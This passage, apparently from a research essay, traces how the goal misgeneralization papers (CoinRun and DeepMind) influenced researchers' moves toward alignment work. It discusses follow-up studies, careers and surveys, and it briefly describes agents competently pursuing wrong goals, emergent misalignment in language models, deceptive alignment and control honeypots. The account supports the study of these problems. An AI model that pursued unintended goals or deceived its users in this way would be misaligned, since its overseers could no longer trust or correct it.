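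The change of test suits their method. To choose a strategy for asking for help without seeing the test levels, they simulate the test by pairing the trained agent, acting as the expert, with a copy that had less training. The copy stands in for an agent that lacks the skill for its new surroundings, but it would be a poor substitute for one that plays well and runs past the coin.

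## Did the papers draw accident researchers toward misalignment?

The papers probably drew few accident researchers toward misalignment. Most of the people who tested goal misgeneralization or tried to prevent it were already worried about advanced AI. A few researchers moved from accidents or generalization toward misalignment in these years, but those who have described their interests publicly seem to have cared about AI safety before they moved. Nobody appears to have said in a public interview, talk or post that either original paper changed a robustness researcher's mind.

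### Who did the follow-up work

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the two researchers at Bath, come closest to the audience the original team had hoped to reach. They thank members of the Bath Reinforcement Learning Lab and none of the original authors. Their money came from the university and a publicly funded doctoral centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI, not from a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk. They begin by warning that advanced systems which competently pursue unintended goals could pose "significant risks to humanity". In the next paragraph they ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently around red school buses than yellow ones. Later they ask whether developers should look for odd behaviour in frontier models early in training.

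One short RL paper thus discusses both everyday accidents and misaligned goals, but it is less clear which interest came first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* on the danger to humanity. The book came out in 2019, two years before the CoinRun result, so they may have picked the experiment because they already accepted Russell's argument.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* came from people much closer to the original team. David Krueger is one of its seven authors. The acknowledgements include Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah, Robert Kirk and Jason Brown, who later wrote the 2026 study of agents with two successive goals. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funds research on AI risk, supported Karim Abdel Sadek, one of the two lead authors.

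Michael Dennis, another of the seven, is a more promising case. In 2020 he and his colleagues proposed the regret-based training that the 2025 paper applied to wrong goals. But his co-authors in 2020 included Russell and Andrew Critch, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI. He therefore had colleagues in alignment before the CoinRun experiment existed, which makes it harder to say whether he moved from robustness to misalignment, as his method clearly did.

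Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave no doubt about their own motive. They call goal misgeneralization a critical open problem for advanced RL agents, and argue that their remedy should improve as AI does, because a more capable system could also serve as a more capable adversary, better at inventing the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. (This assumes that the adversary reliably looks for such situations, and an adversary is itself a trained system that might generalize badly.)

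Before they wrote about misaligned agents, Quentin Delfosse, Kristian Kersting and their colleagues at Darmstadt had worked on policies that people can read and on image networks that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Dillies and colleagues cite that earlier work to show that machine learning models rely on spurious correlations, then write that this is "no different in RL settings" and cite the CoinRun paper. German federal and state ministries paid for the research, partly through a national centre for cybersecurity. The group lists more Atari games and a tool that can run its own causal tests as next steps. This is a clear case of absorption, since the group took up the word "misaligned" and carried on with the research it was already doing.

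### Why citations cannot settle it

All four recent papers in the table below cite Langosco and colleagues, so they would look the same in a citation count. But each bases its concern on something else.

| Paper | Reason for concern | Work it cites for that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Capable systems with unintended goals could endanger humanity | Russell's 2019 book |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Better skills could make a wrong goal more harmful | Ngo and colleagues |
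| Brown and Young | Frontier models behave in unexpected ways after further training | Betley and colleagues, among others |
| Dillies and colleagues | Agents fail on slightly altered games | The Darmstadt group's own Atari studies |

The original papers provided the name and the demonstrations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the distinction between capability failures and goal failures to a 2018 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, rather than to these papers. Christiano called the two kinds "benign" and "malign".

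A citation also doesn't show what its writer believed before reading the paper. A researcher persuaded by the CoinRun videos would cite the paper in the same words as one who was looking for evidence of a danger they already believed in. Telling them apart would require knowing their earlier views or having their own account of what changed their minds.

### Where the original researchers went

Krueger had worked on both generalization and alignment before he joined the CoinRun team, but by his own account he started on the safety side. In *David Krueger*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that he "got into AI" because he was worried about its effects on society, and existential risk in particular. He approached robustness as one way to work on alignment. His listed interests include out-of-distribution generalization, and under that heading he asks how to get deep learning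 systems to generalize "in the ways we intend".

Jacob Pfau, another of the original authors, also stayed in the field. According to NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*, by 2022 Pfau was trying to show that language models fail to generalize honestly, a question clearly related to the CoinRun experiment. MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, has a profile, also titled *Jacob Pfau*, that lists Pfau at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Pfau works there on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. An April 2026 post listed in Pfau's forum profile calls for "a science of motivations for AI models".

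Langosco's later record is thinner. David Krueger's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists a paper that Langosco wrote with Krueger and twenty others.

The career of DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna fits the hoped-for path from accident problems to misalignment surprisingly well. Krakovna lists side effects, specification gaming and power-seeking as past research topics, and the first two correspond to problems in the 2016 agenda on accidents. The current topics are deceptive alignment and AI control, including "honeypots", situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving when it seems safe to do so. But Krakovna helped write the second paper while working as a safety researcher at DeepMind, so the paper seems more like a stage of this move than its cause.

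### Robert Kirk's move to alignment

Kirk's career could give the impression that he was converted from generalization research to alignment. He wrote the main survey of generalization in deep RL, commented on a draft of the CoinRun paper, and later went to work on alignment full time. ML Anthology's *Kirk, Robert* lists later papers on how training from human feedback affects the way language models generalize, what fine-tuning does inside a network, and what happens when a system optimizes a learned reward too hard. Krueger co-wrote several of them. Kirk finished his doctorate in January 2025, and MATS describes him as acting lead of AISI's alignment red-teaming team, which stress-tests models for tendencies that could lead to a loss of control.

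Kirk's own pages cast doubt on this account, because he was already trying to persuade other researchers that safety mattered. A copy of his homepage, on which the newest publications date from late 2021, calls him an aspiring effective altruist and lists AI safety and alignment among his interests, next to RL generalization and out-of-distribution robustness. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize AI risk.) His earliest comments on an alignment forum are about how interpretability could help with alignment. When another reader asked how to get RL researchers to take more interest, Kirk answered that this was much the same as getting the wider machine learning community to think safety was important.

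The CoinRun paper did affect how Kirk wrote. In 2022 he co-wrote a post arguing that very large models trained on fixed data might rely on spurious correlations, and that this could matter for alignment once people used such models to make decisions. A reader asked why the post said "objective misgeneralisation". Kirk had no particular reason, and changed it to "goal misgeneralisation", which he called the standard term, though a recent one. The name had caught on quickly, at least among people who read alignment forums.

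### What researchers have said about their views

The closest thing to testimony is a January 2023 interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, given about a year and a half after the first preprint. Krueger describes a mutual lack of understanding between machine learning researchers and people worried about existential safety. He thought this mattered a great deal because he was pessimistic about purely technical solutions and expected that academics would have to agree not to build or deploy certain systems. In the published highlights, he does not credit any paper with narrowing the gap, including the one most obviously intended to do so, which he co-wrote.

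A conversation may do more than a paper to change a researcher's mind. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* covers interviews from February and March 2022, before the ICML paper and ChatGPT, in which machine learning researchers discussed the alignment problem and the incentives that might lead an AI system to protect itself or gain power. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This doesn't show that they changed research topics, and people tend to be polite to their interviewers, but it is better evidence that researchers changed their minds than anything available for the goal misgeneralization papers.

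In a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a strong majority thought that AI safety research should be a priority (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The survey came out in May 2021, the same month as the first CoinRun preprint, so neither paper can have caused this support. The result gives a rough starting point, but general support is a poor measure of engagement because "safety" can cover a reliable medical classifier as easily as an agent with the wrong goal.

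*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2023, which again found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserved more priority. The samples and questions differ too much to measure a trend by comparing this result with the 2021 one. Respondents may also consider the research important without wanting to do it themselves.

Thomas Dietterich's reaction to that survey is more revealing than the totals. He had helped organise the 2021 workshop where the CoinRun team presented their poster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he liked some of the survey's questions but complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher takes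 as given. He wanted a careful analysis of risks and policies to reduce them.

Nothing shows that Dietterich studied the poster, and his comments were about a questionnaire, not goal misgeneralization. But he takes the reliability of AI seriously, as did the researchers the team had in mind, and he still found the existential framing unhelpful. A researcher could accept that an agent learned to run to the right and still fully share his objection.

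*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, including some who worked on AI safety. Many had little familiarity with core safety concepts. The survey also tested how different safety arguments changed people's views, and a similar design could test whether the CoinRun result persuades anyone. The paper mentions an earlier finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. If that is right, a conference paper built on a benchmark they knew was a sensible way to approach them, but the low familiarity in 2025 suggests that a good format wasn't enough.

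### Chatbots, public warnings and emergent misalignment

Any effect the papers had would be hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a few months after the ICML paper and only weeks after DeepMind's. A robustness researcher who became interested in misalignment in 2023 had almost certainly used a chatbot by then, whether or not they had read about the coin experiment.

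Krueger's own teaching reflects this. The slides for *AI Safety and AI Alignment* (Krueger, 2023), a summer-school lecture, begin with people's hopes for deep learning, then show a well-known 2013 result on the strange mistakes of image networks, followed by GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The lecture turns to a list of safety problems only after these examples, using DeepMind researchers' categories of specification, robustness and assurance. A failing image classifier and a chatbot were the natural way to introduce the subject to students in 2023.

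Public warnings are another possible cause, and Krueger was involved in those too. He initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which prominent researchers and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was also a research director on the founding team of what became AISI. Krueger could easily have changed someone's mind that year without their hearing of CoinRun. The statement also gave sceptical researchers a reason to look at the subject that no experiment could supply, because colleagues they respected had signed it.

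By 2025, researchers had also started to find examples in language models. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, whose team did the work, now lists it first among his research interests.

Emergent misalignment isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training examples themselves showed bad behaviour, so the model didn't simply draw the wrong lesson from a correct training signal. But both raise the question of how a system's aims carry over from the situations it trained on to others. For anyone who cares about that question, hostile behaviour in a widely used kind of chatbot is more pressing than a mouse going to the wrong corner.

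Brown and Young take their definition of goal misgeneralization from the two original papers, but part of their motivation comes from Betley and colleagues, one of several groups they cite that found worrying behaviour after further training. They write that those findings show what can go wrong but don't explain how it comes about, so they went back to small agents in mazes, where they could vary the training history at will. Young is affiliated with Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation, as well as with Cambridge, and Brown had already advised on the minimax-regret work, so neither is an obvious newcomer. Still, their paper makes it plausible that the 2022 work provided a concept and a way to run experiments, and that language models made the problem seem urgent.

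### "Weird stuff"

Language models might have lent more support to the idea of goal misgeneralization if their failures in 2022 had looked more like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In the DeepMind team's unpublished test of a model that summarized news articles, the model sometimes made up facts about essays, as the team had predicted. But Shah recalled that the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

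This was one informal test, which Shah described from memory, and it provides little evidence about language models in general. But it illustrates a difficulty with the concept of goal misgeneralization, because a model that merely becomes erratic doesn't count as an example. The team's two published language-model examples were easy to dispute, since Gopher might have been copying its prompt and InstructGPT's reward might have been at fault. So when machine learning researchers turned to language models a few weeks later, the most convincing demonstrations were still in video games and small grids.

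That probably limited the idea's reach among researchers who had moved on from games. Someone trying to explain why a chatbot misbehaved in 2023 had simpler explanations, such as incompetence or a badly chosen reward. Showing that a system is competent is much less of an obstacle now. The web searches that Yang and colleagues studied in 2026 were skilful but unnecessary, though they still called the problem a shortcut. Ruling out a badly chosen reward is still difficult. Shah and his colleagues expected this to get harder, because the more complicated a system is, the harder it is to work out what its training would have rewarded in a case that never came up.
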